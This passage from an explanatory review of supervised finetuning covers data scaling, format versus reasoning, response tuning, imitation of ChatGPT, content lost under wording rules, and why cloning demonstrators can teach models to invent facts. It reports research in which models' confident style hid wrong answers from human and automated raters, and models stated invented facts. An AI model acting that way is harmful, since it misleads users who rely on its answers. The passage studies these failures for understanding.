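Here $P$ is accuracy in per cent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics word problems, $a$ was 19.47 and $b$ was 7.66. The formula gives accuracies of about 36 per cent after 100 examples, 48 per cent after 1,000 and 62 per cent after 7,500. The model therefore reaches more than half of its final accuracy after 100 examples, but it is still far from its best.

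A larger $b$ means extra data helps less. With ten times as many examples, this model's accuracy rose by a factor of about 1.35 in mathematics but only 1.10 in coding, where $b$ was 23.43. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since it would give a mathematics accuracy above 100 per cent at around 280,000 examples.

The team also trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 from GSM8K. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 per cent of the GSM8K test problems, and the copy trained on mathematics solved 46.5 per cent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using the instructions from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4 per cent of the time and the mathematics copy's only 0.24 per cent. Apparently, GPT-4o could prefer a wrong answer to a correct one because it was more polished. On multihop questions, its preferences did favour the more accurate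 model, so such ratings are not always misleading.

A much larger study found less benefit from extra data. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of around 7 billion parameters. For three of the base models, they compared training on 1,000 examples with training on 20,000 and found that the larger sets did not consistently improve accuracy.

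The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Raghavendra and colleagues trained and tested models on the same kind of problem, whereas Harada and colleagues tested each model on a broad range of benchmarks, most of them unrelated to its training data. The power law also predicts small gains from some general data. For Llama-3-8B trained on Dolly and tested on instruction following, 20 times as many examples would multiply the score by only about 1.15.

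In the large comparison, LIMA's few, carefully chosen examples did not bring substantial gains over equally sized samples of Alpaca and UltraChat, a large set of machine-written conversations. Perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text, was a better guide to which datasets helped. Datasets with low perplexity for the base model tended to improve it more, even when their subject was less similar to the test. This suggests that finetuning works best when it builds on patterns the model has already learned, although a correlation across ten datasets can't establish the cause.

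### New reasoning or a better format

Higher accuracy after finetuning could mean that a model has learned a new skill, or that it could already solve the problems and has learned to present its answers in a useful way. To separate the two explanations, Raghavendra and colleagues collected wrong answers from Llama-3 models at different stages of finetuning and had GPT-4o label the mistakes. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic mistakes continued to fall as the training set grew.

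Raghavendra and colleagues took this as evidence that finetuning improves reasoning as well as style. But they acknowledged that the models might instead have learned to apply reasoning skills they already had, and counting errors can't show which explanation is right. In a later blog post, Raghavendra wrote that a little SFT gives a model the habit of reasoning in several steps, even if the steps are often wrong, and that further examples bring smaller gains for their cost.

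Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor’s New Reasoning*, gave format most of the credit. They finetuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, on sets of just ten worked solutions. They then damaged the solutions in various ways to see which parts mattered. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests:

| Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.8 |
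| Ten correct worked solutions | 64.0 |
| Ten worked solutions with wrong answers | 62.6 |
| Ten solutions with disrupted steps | 52.4 |
| Ten solutions with garbled characters | 51.6 |
| Ten solutions whose working did not match the final answer | 46.7 |
| Ten final answers without any working | 8.3 |

Wrong answers in the training examples lowered the model's score by only 1.4 points, while correct answers without working made it far worse than the base model. Ten examples can hardly teach a model mathematics, especially when their answers are wrong, so most of the model's gain from finetuning must have come from ability it already had. Even with up to 2,500 examples from each source, the model never beat the score it reached with ten.

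However, researchers use the word "format" in different ways. Yang, Huang and colleagues use it for the whole step-by-step solution, while Raghavendra and colleagues use it for the layout of an answer and count errors in the steps as errors of reasoning. Writing out steps helps a model calculate. To work out 12 × 7 + 5, a model that first writes "12 × 7 = 84" can read the 84 back before adding 5. A model trained to give only final answers loses that help. Teaching a model to show its working may therefore change what it can solve, even if it adds no mathematical knowledge.

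The result also depended heavily on the base model. On a slightly wider set of tests, ten examples raised the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B's score only from 3.6 to 11.2, while Meta's tuned version scored 38.9. DeepSeek-Math-7B went from 9.9 to 10.2, while its tuned version scored 37.8. Ten examples were not enough to bring out whatever skills these models already had. Their developers' tuning may have added new skills, or it may have used far more data to make existing ones usable.

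Evidence from inside models favours the second explanation, at least in part. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* compared features (patterns of internal activity that researchers can link to some behaviour) in base and finetuned models. The comparison indicated that SFT repurposed features for reasoning that were already in the base model instead of creating new ones. Blocking the shared features eliminated the finetuned model's reasoning.

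### Training on answers without instructions

If pretraining already teaches a model to understand requests, finetuning might not need to include any. An, Kim and Kim (2024) tested this in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* with a method they call response tuning. They removed the instruction from every training example, leaving only a marker for the assistant's turn and the answer, and trained with the usual loss. At test time, they put a user's instruction before the marker, as in an ordinary chat.

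They trained Llama, Gemma and Mistral base models this way, using answers from Alpaca, Dolly and LIMA. Human evaluators rated the models' answers to 805 new instructions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the evaluators accepted 87 to 97 per cent of answers after response tuning, depending on the training set, and 93 to 99 per cent after normal instruction tuning. They rejected 95 per cent of the base model's answers. The base model could evidently connect a request to a suitable answer, but it rarely did so until it had learned from training what assistants' answers look like.

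Including the instructions in training still helped a little. When evaluators compared the two kinds of Llama model, they judged most pairs a tie, but they preferred the instruction-tuned model in 13 to 21 per cent of cases and the response-tuned one in only 4 to 7 per cent. An and colleagues examined the comparisons that the response-tuned models lost and found that the instruction-tuned models more often chose a format that suited the request. Training on requests paired with their answers seems to teach a model when to write a list, for example, and when to write a paragraph.

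The method even taught models to refuse unsafe requests. The researchers mixed 100 to 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary answers, again without the requests that prompted them. The models needed more example refusals than instruction-tuned models did to refuse at similar rates. Each example explained the policy behind the refusal, so the training data described what to refuse, but the models still had to recognise when a new request fell under the policy.

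These results are strong evidence that the ability to follow instructions comes largely from pretraining, but they provide little evidence about other skills. A model may respond to a request for a proof by attempting one, but still be unable to prove the theorem. Llama's score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, fell from 55.7 to 43.6 per cent after response tuning on Alpaca answers, and to 51.0 per cent after normal instruction tuning.

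### How much information finetuning has to add

Part of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a quantity that researchers can estimate: how much information one must add to a model to reach a chosen score. They define the complexity of a task for a given model as

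$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score and $\theta$ is the model's weights. $P$ is a program that may use the model, and $\mathrm{len}(P)$ is its length in bits. The formula picks out the shortest program that reaches the target. If a task is hard to solve from scratch but needs only a short program once the model is available, most of the necessary information was already in the model.

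Some of the researchers' programs contained a prompt with solved examples. Others contained LoRA weights, or training examples that they used to finetune the model before answering. The model's own weights and standard software libraries did not count towards a program's length.

The model itself compressed the prompts and training examples, so text it already predicted well took few bits. A token with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit, while a token with a probability of 0.001 takes about ten. The number of bits is the same quantity as the SFT loss, which is measured in nats.

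Some of the programs that adapted the models were tiny. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of GSM8K problems. A program of about 545 bytes brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2 per cent, and one of 151 kilobytes brought it to 78.4 per cent. For translation from English to French, a program of about 500 bytes raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations.

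Reaching a model's best score could take a much longer program. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, kept improving on GSM8K until programs reached about 6.2 gigabytes. After its developers' full post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues concluded that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training shortens the program needed to reach it. However, the developers had included GSM8K training problems in the post-training data, which may explain part of the drop in program length. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent, so it did more than shorten the program needed for a score the researchers could already reach.

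This definition makes the hypothesis testable. A researcher can name a task, a target score and a size limit, then look for a program that meets them. Finding one confirms the hypothesis for that task, but a failed search doesn't refute it, because a shorter program may exist and no procedure can compute the minimum length. The definition also intentionally sets no threshold for how short a program must be to count as superficial.

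The definition also changes what the critics have to show. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* counted knowledge as superficial if a model could express it after training only its output layer, and found that reasoning needed more than that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replied that training only the output layer is a poor test because it gives programs that are neither short nor accurate. They answered Raghavendra and colleagues by making the target score part of the definition, since a task may need little information for a good score and much more for the best one. That reply is reasonable, but it means abandoning the claim that a few examples bring a model to its best performance.

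A short program may also encode more than style. Several sentences of plain English fit in 545 bytes, and they could contain several facts the model never knew. The measure shows how much a model lacks for a task, but not whether the missing part is a fact, a method or a style.

### What changes as training continues

Most of the benefit of finetuning may come early in the process. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tracked this in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* using what they call interactions, which are groups of words in the prompt that together raise or lower a model's confidence in its next words. In one of their examples, "laws", "of" and "motion" together make a model more confident in "acceleration".

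The researchers tracked which interactions disappeared, survived or emerged during SFT. Most of those that disappeared looked like noise. They involved many words, their positive and negative effects nearly cancelled out, and a model with a different architecture did not share them. This removal happened within about the first 1,000 training steps. After that, training mainly added new interactions that also looked like noise, while the gap between training loss and loss on new data widened. A widening gap usually indicates overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't carry over to other text.

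On this evidence, SFT mostly strengthens reliable patterns that a model already has. But Zhang and colleagues count a pattern as generalisable only if another model shares it, so their test could misclassify something new that finetuning taught only one model as noise. They also used LoRA to finetune models that were already instruction-tuned, on Dolly and on narrow tasks such as labelling emotions. The first round of SFT on a base model may teach it more.

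Stopping training early can also hide gains. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* finds that when models are trained on long worked reasoning, their performance outside the training subject first falls, then recovers and improves as training continues. Testing a model during the dip would suggest that it had only memorised its examples. How long to train therefore seems to depend on the data and the base model.

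### Facts from after pretraining

The claim that finetuning adds no new facts is easier to test than the claim about skills, because researchers can choose facts that didn't exist when the model was pretrained. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ends. They wrote a direct question about each event, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a follow-up that took a further step, such as who that artist's father is.

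They finetuned the model on the direct questions and their answers, then tested it on both kinds of question. They did the same with a copy that they had first trained to answer multihop questions using older facts:

| Model | Direct questions, before and after | Follow-up questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8%, then 65% | 12%, then 37% |
| Copy first trained on multihop questions | 32%, then 81% | 27%, then 55% |

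The direct questions prove little, since the models had trained on them and could have memorised the answers. The follow-ups are a better test because they weren't in the training data. The base model's gain on these could still come partly from learning how to lay out an answer. The other copy had already learned the layout, so its rise from 27 to 55 per cent is good evidence that it learned new facts and could use them.

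Finetuning can therefore teach facts, though often slowly. Putting the event in the prompt was more effective than finetuning on it. With the event in the prompt, the copy trained on multihop questions answered 71 per cent of the follow-ups correctly. After finetuning, false statements about the events remained a major cause of wrong answers in both models.

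## Does the right style make a model more useful?

The right style makes a model more useful if the model already has the knowledge a task requires. Style can't supply missing knowledge, and a confident, well-organised answer may hide the gap from the reader. Tuned models can also depend on their usual style, so a trivial rule about wording can make them leave out much of the information they would otherwise give.

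People may call an answer useful because it does what the user asked, because it is correct and complete, or just because they like it better than another answer. Suppose a patient asks for a 50-word summary of a drug's side effects. A fluent 50-word answer follows the instruction even if it omits the one dangerous side effect. The patient, unaware of the omission, may well prefer it to a clumsy answer that mentions the danger.

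### What InstructGPT gained from SFT

Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to compare answers from several versions of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Plain GPT-3 came last. GPT-3 with a prompt designed to make it follow instructions did better, the SFT model did better still, and the models that had also gone through RL came first. The prompted version was a strong baseline, because two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best prompt, and the team used the one whose answers the reward model scored highest.

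It is less clear how much better SFT is than prompting, because the comparisons conflict. Labelers preferred the versions of GPT-3 finetuned on FLAN and T0 to the SFT model in only 29.8 and 26.8 per cent of comparisons. They rated those two versions about as highly as prompted GPT-3, which suggests that the SFT model might also beat prompted GPT-3 about seven times in ten. But labelers preferred the final InstructGPT to prompted GPT-3 in 71 per cent of comparisons, and to the SFT model in 73.4 per cent. If SFT were far better than prompting, InstructGPT should have beaten the SFT model less often than it beat prompted GPT-3.

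SFT made the answers more suitable for an assistant. OpenAI reported that labelers judged 81.1 per cent of GPT-3's answers appropriate for a customer assistant, compared with 88.0 per cent after SFT. Its moon-landing example shows this kind of improvement, although the InstructGPT model in it had also gone through RL. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 listed more requests, while InstructGPT replied that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth. InstructGPT's reply is thin, but it answers the request at a six-year-old's level.

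SFT did much less for the content of answers on TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions. With six solved questions in its prompt, the largest GPT-3 gave true answers to 28.4 per cent of the questions before SFT and 51.5 per cent after it. But most of the additional true answers told the reader little, so the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 25.1 to 27.1 per cent.

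The SFT models' loss on held-out examples began to worsen after one pass through the training data, but labelers' ratings kept improving, so the team trained for 16 passes. Labelers evidently valued something other than a close match to the wording of the reference answers.

Labelers also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even though the smaller model almost certainly knew less. The smaller model had gone through RL as well as SFT, so SFT doesn't explain the whole result. Still, the result shows that much of GPT-3's knowledge was of little use to people who couldn't easily get at it.

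A model's answer can also accept a false premise in the question. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it answered that some experts believe doing so helps the brain come out of its altered state. It offered further theories, then noted that no hard scientific evidence supported them. The answer was orderly, relevant and cautious in tone, but it never pointed out that the question made no sense. The researchers suspected that the training data contained too few questions with false premises.

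OpenAI still presents SFT mainly as a way to shape how a model responds. Its developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, recommends the method for classification, nuanced translation, generating content in a specific format and correcting failures to follow instructions, but does not list adding knowledge as a use.

### Models that imitated ChatGPT

In early 2023, many developers hoped that finetuning on ChatGPT's answers would give small open models most of ChatGPT's abilities. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of publicly shared ChatGPT conversations and answers.

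In the first evaluation, about 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70 per cent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. As with LIMA's ratings, this figure includes ties.

However, on standard tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, models trained on the broad collection of ChatGPT answers did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Scores improved with a larger base model but not with more imitation data.

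The researchers also tried imitating ChatGPT on one narrow task. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the manner of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and finetuned LLaMA models on those alone. The scores on Natural Questions were:

| Model | No imitation | Broad ChatGPT data | Data resembling the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

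ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrow data closed about two-thirds of the gap for the 13-billion-parameter model, while the broad data widened it. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model can learn to imitate one behaviour fairly easily, but that matching ChatGPT in general would take an enormous and very diverse dataset, or a better base model.

These scores probably reflect answer format as well as knowledge. The test counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches a reference answer. If the reference is "1988", a model trained to chat may lose the point by replying with a full sentence, while one trained to reply in a few words may gain it without knowing anything new. Gudibande and colleagues attributed the losses to a tension between conversational training data and the tests. So neither the fall from 20 to 15 nor the rise to 27 shows that the model's knowledge changed. The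 lack of improvement across several kinds of test is better evidence that broad imitation added little ability.

Copying ChatGPT's style still had some value. The imitation models stayed on task where the base models often didn't, and they produced less toxic text because they also learned from ChatGPT to decline some requests. Gudibande and colleagues recommended imitation for developers who have a strong base model and want to avoid paying people to write training answers. Later projects such as Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 started from much stronger base models than the ones in this experiment, which helps explain why they could use other models' answers so heavily.

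### How a confident style misled the raters

To find out why the crowd workers had been so impressed, Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the models copied ChatGPT's style. They also compared ChatGPT's answers with a second set of its own answers to the same prompts, which gives a rough upper limit for any imitator:

| Measure | LLaMA before imitation | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
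|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

By these measures, the imitation model's responses were nearly as similar to ChatGPT's as ChatGPT's were to each other. Its tone was already authoritative after 20 million tokens, the smallest amount in the comparison.

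One pair of answers shows how this style could hide errors. ChatGPT and the imitation model were asked how actor-critic methods, a family of RL algorithms, improve on an older algorithm called REINFORCE. Both gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT correctly explained that actor-critic methods add a critic, a second network that estimates how good a situation is. The imitation model wrote that REINFORCE already used a separate critic for each action, but standard REINFORCE has no critic. The researchers judged the imitation model's whole answer to be wrong.

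A rater can see at a glance that an answer is organised and confident, but has to know the subject or look it up to notice that the answer is false. The crowd workers were not especially careless: the team had chosen people with good records on earlier jobs, and had removed programming questions because such raters couldn't reliably judge them. When a person writes a clear and detailed explanation, it is presumably a fair sign that they know the subject. Finetuning makes this sign less reliable, because a model can learn to write like an expert from a few thousand examples without learning what the expert knows.

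Automated judges have a similar weakness. When Gudibande and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare answers, its ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. GPT-4o later preferred the LIMA-trained copy of Llama-3-8B to a copy that was three times as accurate on mathematics problems. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system for simulating human feedback, automated and human rankings of training methods had a correlation of 0.98. That makes the simulation a good substitute for human raters, but automated judges may share people's mistakes, so the correlation doesn't show that either ranking put the most accurate models first.

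Human and automated judges disagreed about some models in *AlpacaFarm*. Human annotators gave a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with RL a slightly higher win rate than ChatGPT (55.1 against 52.9 per cent), while the automated judges put ChatGPT well ahead (61.4 against 46.8 per cent). Few people would conclude from the human ratings that the small LLaMA model was more capable than ChatGPT. The human annotators also rated an SFT model trained on 10,000 examples a little above one trained on 52,000.

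The experiments with raters show that style can sway judgements of quality, but they don't measure how often it leads users to act on false information. A user who relies on an answer to make a decision may check a claim that a crowd worker paid to compare two answers would let pass, or may see only one answer and have nothing to compare it with. Ziems and colleagues still list over-reliance among the open questions about how language models affect users, and argue that these questions require studies of people as well as tests of models.

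### Losing content when the usual style is unavailable

If finetuning teaches a general ability to be helpful, a small restriction on wording shouldn't matter much. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, tested this with 40 prompts that called for explanations, advice, comparisons or technical detail. They asked each question normally and then with one of eight rules added:

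- no commas, no colons or no semicolons
- no bullet points, numbered lists or dashes
- no use of the word "the"
- no linking words such as "however" and "therefore"
- no commas or colons, or no commas or bullet points

The rules were ordinary instructions in the prompt. The software didn't block any tokens, and none of the rules limited the length of an answer.

All seven tuned models in the study gave less thorough answers when restricted. Another language model read the normal and restricted answers side by side and scored each from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness. Average scores fell by 14 to 48 per cent, depending on the model and the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, the score fell by 17.4 per cent for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 48.1 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Larger size did not prevent the drop, which was 34.7 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 and 25.9 per cent for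 the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1.

Some rules lowered scores much more than others. Banning commas lowered the Qwen model's score by 71 per cent, while banning bullet points lowered it by 18 per cent and the Mistral model's by only 3. Banning the word "the", which has nothing to do with punctuation or layout, also cut Qwen's score by about half.

The restricted answers could have been shorter without being worse if they had dropped only padding, so the researchers checked whether they had also lost facts. For eight of the prompts and three of the models, GPT-4o listed 11 to 20 factual claims in each normal answer, then looked for them in the restricted answers, counting paraphrases as matches. On average, the restricted answers kept 49.8 per cent of the claims. With bullet points banned, answers kept 89 per cent of their length but only 58 per cent of their claims, a loss that is hard to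 explain as dropped padding.

The 49.8 per cent figure probably overstates the loss, since two unrestricted answers to the same question wouldn't contain identical claims either. When ChatGPT's first answer used a list, for example, its second did so only 83 per cent of the time. The count also omits any new claims in the restricted answers. Human ratings still support the main finding. Ten evaluators with scientific or technical training scored 960 pairs without knowing which answers were restricted. Comprehensiveness scores fell by 17 per cent for Mistral, 27 per cent for Llama and 47 per cent for Qwen. Scores for coverage, correctness and other aspects of the information fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as scores for verbosity and readability.

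### Is competence tied to a habitual format?

The models could write longer answers under the same rules. In a further test with ten prompts and two of the rules, no commas and no "the", the researchers let the models answer freely and then asked them to rewrite their answers to obey the rule. The table shows how much of the normal answer's length remained:

| Model | Answering under the rule | Answering freely, then rewriting |
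|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 13% | 59% |

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues concluded that the rules interfere with planning. On their account, instruction tuning teaches a model a small number of templates for good answers, such as an opening line, a list with explanations and a summary. When a rule forbids part of the template, the model has no other well-practised way to give a full answer, so it gives a brief one instead. If the model already has a full answer to work from, it can change the wording to fit the rule.

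The rewriting test doesn't quite prove this. The rewrite request included an instruction to keep the answer comprehensive, which the original request lacked. A fairer test would include that instruction in both requests. The recovery figures also measure length, which is only a rough guide to content. Without commas, Qwen recovered only 40 per cent of its length, so the rule itself seems to have made full answers harder to write, at least for that model.

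Prose without commas is unusual, but the difficulty of predicting it is not a sufficient reason for models to avoid it. The researchers measured this difficulty as perplexity, using the base models. For Llama and Mistral, the rewritten answers had only 1.15 to 1.51 times the perplexity of normal ones. For Qwen, the long rewritten answers had lower perplexity than the short ones the model had produced under the rule.

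The strongest evidence that tuning is responsible comes from the base models. They faced the same questions and rules, with these average scores for comprehensiveness from GPT-4o:

| Model family | Base model, normal → restricted | Tuned model, normal → restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.36 → 5.88 | 8.89 → 6.59 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.01 → 5.33 | 8.28 → 6.84 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.82 → 6.23 | 8.97 → 4.66 |

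The rules had small and inconsistent effects on the base models, and slightly improved Qwen's answers. But the base models started from much lower scores, which had less room to fall. The comparison is also informative only if the base models followed the rules, since a ban on commas wouldn't shorten the answers of a model that ignored it. Even under the rules, the tuned Llama and Mistral models scored at least as well as their base models did without the rules. Tuning had raised their scores a lot, and the rules removed part of that gain. Only the tuned Qwen model scored clearly below its base model.

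The researchers also fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe, to predict the length of an answer from the model's internal representation of the prompt, before the model had written a word. The probe explained between 51 and 94 per cent of the variation in length for the tuned models, and did worse than guessing the average length for the base models. This shows that the information needed to predict a short answer is already present when a tuned model starts writing. The result is weaker evidence for templates than it first appears, because a probe that only detected the words "do not use commas" would also predict length well in any model that shortens its answers in response to them.

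The most suggestive result came from asking models to skip their conversational opener, such as "Certainly!". The Qwen model's answers shrank from 448 words to 113 and lost 40 per cent of their comprehensiveness, while the Llama model's lost about 18 per cent. This fits the earlier finding that the first few words of an answer can steer the rest. On the template account, the opener triggers the full answer, and without it the model begins a shorter one. A simpler explanation is that people who ask for no preamble often want a brief reply, and a model may have learned to give them one. That explanation is harder to apply to the ban on "the".

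Companies routinely give models instructions of this kind. Asking for a professional tone made the two models' answers 13 and 20 per cent less comprehensive, and asking for the hedged language that lawyers like made both about 26 per cent less comprehensive, even though neither instruction called for less information.

These results don't isolate the effect of SFT, because most of the tuned models had also gone through preference training or RL, which reward particular kinds of answer too. Mistral's model was the least affected, and an earlier version of it had gone through SFT alone. This might mean that the later stages cause much of the fragility, but one model is very weak evidence. The finished 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model lost 37.7 per cent, and researchers could get better evidence by running the same test on its published copies from after SFT and after DPO.

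### Scoring answers alone or side by side

Scoring answers one at a time can hide a drop in quality. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the Llama-3.1-8B answers in two ways. When it scored each answer separately, the rules appeared to reduce quality by an average of 3.5 per cent. When it compared the normal and restricted answers side by side, the drop was 23.4 per cent. For the ban on bullet points, it found no drop when scoring answers separately, but a 12.9 per cent drop when comparing them.

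A short answer can be accurate and well written but give no sign of what it leaves out. An explanation that gives three causes of a war looks complete until the reader sees another that gives six. Scores for single answers also tend to cluster near the top of the scale. The normal answers averaged 8.54 out of 10, and the averages for restricted answers ranged from 7.94 to 8.54.

The two results differ partly because the single-answer score averaged four qualities, whereas the 23.4 per cent drop was in comprehensiveness alone. An answer can lose detail without losing accuracy, so the average would fall less than comprehensiveness. The researchers tested this contrast on only one model.

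Comparing answers side by side is a good way to find omissions, but not a reliable way to find errors. The crowd workers who rated the ChatGPT imitations also saw two answers at once. If the answers disagreed about REINFORCE, a careful reader could tell from the comparison that at least one was wrong, but not which one.

A comparison can also produce a winner when neither answer is acceptable. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) therefore let assessors mark both answers as failures. The assessors preferred a model finetuned on curated examples in 51.3 per cent of judgements, preferred its baseline in 14.4 per cent, and called 19.8 per cent ties. They marked both answers as failures in the remaining 14.4 per cent, which a forced choice would have counted as wins for one model or the other.

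## Why might copying correct answers teach a model to invent answers?

People who write training answers usually know the facts they write down. A model that copies them learns to state facts just as confidently, whether or not it knows them. When it meets a question it can't answer, it may invent a plausible answer. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg each gave a version of this argument between 2021 and 2023. Their explanation of how the habit could form is convincing, but it doesn't establish Goldberg's further claim that only reinforcement learning can prevent it.

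### A demonstrator who knows more than the model

In *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, Leo Gao (2021) argued that behaviour cloning goes wrong when the human demonstrator and the model know different things. Suppose a shop's employees can see each customer's city on their screens. A customer asks where to return a kettle, and an employee replies, "Your nearest branch is in Leeds." The shop later finetunes a model on the messages and replies, without the information from the screens.

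From messages like this one, the model can work out only that the customer has a 60 per cent chance of living in Leeds and a 40 per cent chance of living in York. It ought to ask. But no employee ever asked, because they could all see the answer. The table gives the average loss for three ways of replying, treating each reply as a single choice and assuming the 60–40 split is accurate:

| Probability of naming Leeds | Probability of naming York | Probability of asking | Average loss (nats) |
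|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.85 |

Training pushes the model towards the first row. If software then samples replies from these probabilities, the model names the wrong city 48 per cent of the time. If it instead picks the likeliest reply, the model always names Leeds and is wrong 40 per cent of the time. In both cases the customer reads a flat statement that shows none of the uncertainty in the model's probabilities.

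In general, if $x$ is the input the model sees, $z$ is the fact only the demonstrator sees and $a$ is the reply, a model that imitates perfectly learns

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_z p(a \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x)$$

Sampling a reply from this sum is the same as guessing a value for $z$ and then replying as the demonstrator would have if they had seen that value. In Gao's words, the model will "randomly hallucinate facts" when it should be looking for information. If developers forget to supply a fact that the demonstrators relied on, the model's reply won't show that the fact was missing.

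Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, had already proved a version of this for agents that learn to act by copying a teacher. When several situations look identical to the student but not to the teacher, the best possible imitator learns the average of the teacher's actions across them. *RAIL* (2026) describes the same problem in simulated control tasks, and adds that it isn't solved by a common improvement on behaviour cloning, in which the student acts for itself and each situation it reaches is labelled with the action the teacher would have taken. This doesn't help because the teacher's choice still depends on information the student lacks.

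If the model instead knows more than the demonstrator, it learns to ask for information it doesn't need and then to ignore what it knows, so its decisions are no better than the demonstrator's. Gao considered this less dangerous, though it wastes effort and can make a model look less knowledgeable than it is. A model might invent facts in one subject and hold back what it knows in another.

Copying can cause mistakes even when the model and the person it copies have the same information. Suppose a person is good at mental arithmetic and rarely uses a calculator. Given the same sums, a model that is bad at mental arithmetic and copies that person will use the calculator too rarely.

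### Treating a guess as evidence

The model's reply also becomes part of the text it reads next, so it can make matters worse by treating its own guess as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, but not told where the prize is, picks each box half the time. It then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because the opened box always contained one in its training data.

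In the shop example, employees named Leeds only to customers who lived there. Once the model has written "Leeds", its later predictions treat the customer's city as settled:

$$P(\text{Leeds} \mid \text{reply names Leeds}) = 1$$

The model's own guess is not evidence of where the customer lives, so the probability should have stayed at 0.6. Ortega and colleagues write the correct quantity as $P(\text{Leeds} \mid do(\text{reply names Leeds}))$, where "do" marks something the model did rather than observed. A model that ignores this difference may then give the opening hours of the Leeds branch and directions from the station. A wrong guess then leads to several false statements, each consistent with it.

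### Schulman's function over stored facts

Gao's argument applies to any information the model lacks. In a 2023 talk at the University of California, Berkeley, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, John Schulman applied similar reasoning to facts that a model must recall from its weights. Schulman co-founded OpenAI and helped develop InstructGPT.

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman compared a pretrained model's knowledge to a knowledge graph, a network that links related items such as *Star Wars* and science fiction. Finetuning teaches the model a function that produces answers from this graph. If the graph already contains the genre of *Star Wars*, training on a question about it teaches the model to look up and state stored facts, without adding a new one.

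Another example might pair a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the correct answer, "Solo". But if the model never learned about the film in pretraining, the example trains it to answer without having the information.

The model might learn either of two functions. The first states a fact if the graph contains it and otherwise outputs "I don't know". The second always gives the most plausible answer it can. On the *Star Wars* question, both produce the target, so training on an example the model already knows favours neither guessing nor abstaining. On the Han Solo question, the first might give "Solo" a probability of 0.001 and the second a probability of 0.05. Their losses would be 6.9 and 3.0 nats, so training favours the function that guesses.

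The Han Solo question is a slightly awkward example because a model could sensibly guess the title from the question. A question about the film's release date would be a better example.

### Goldberg's fork

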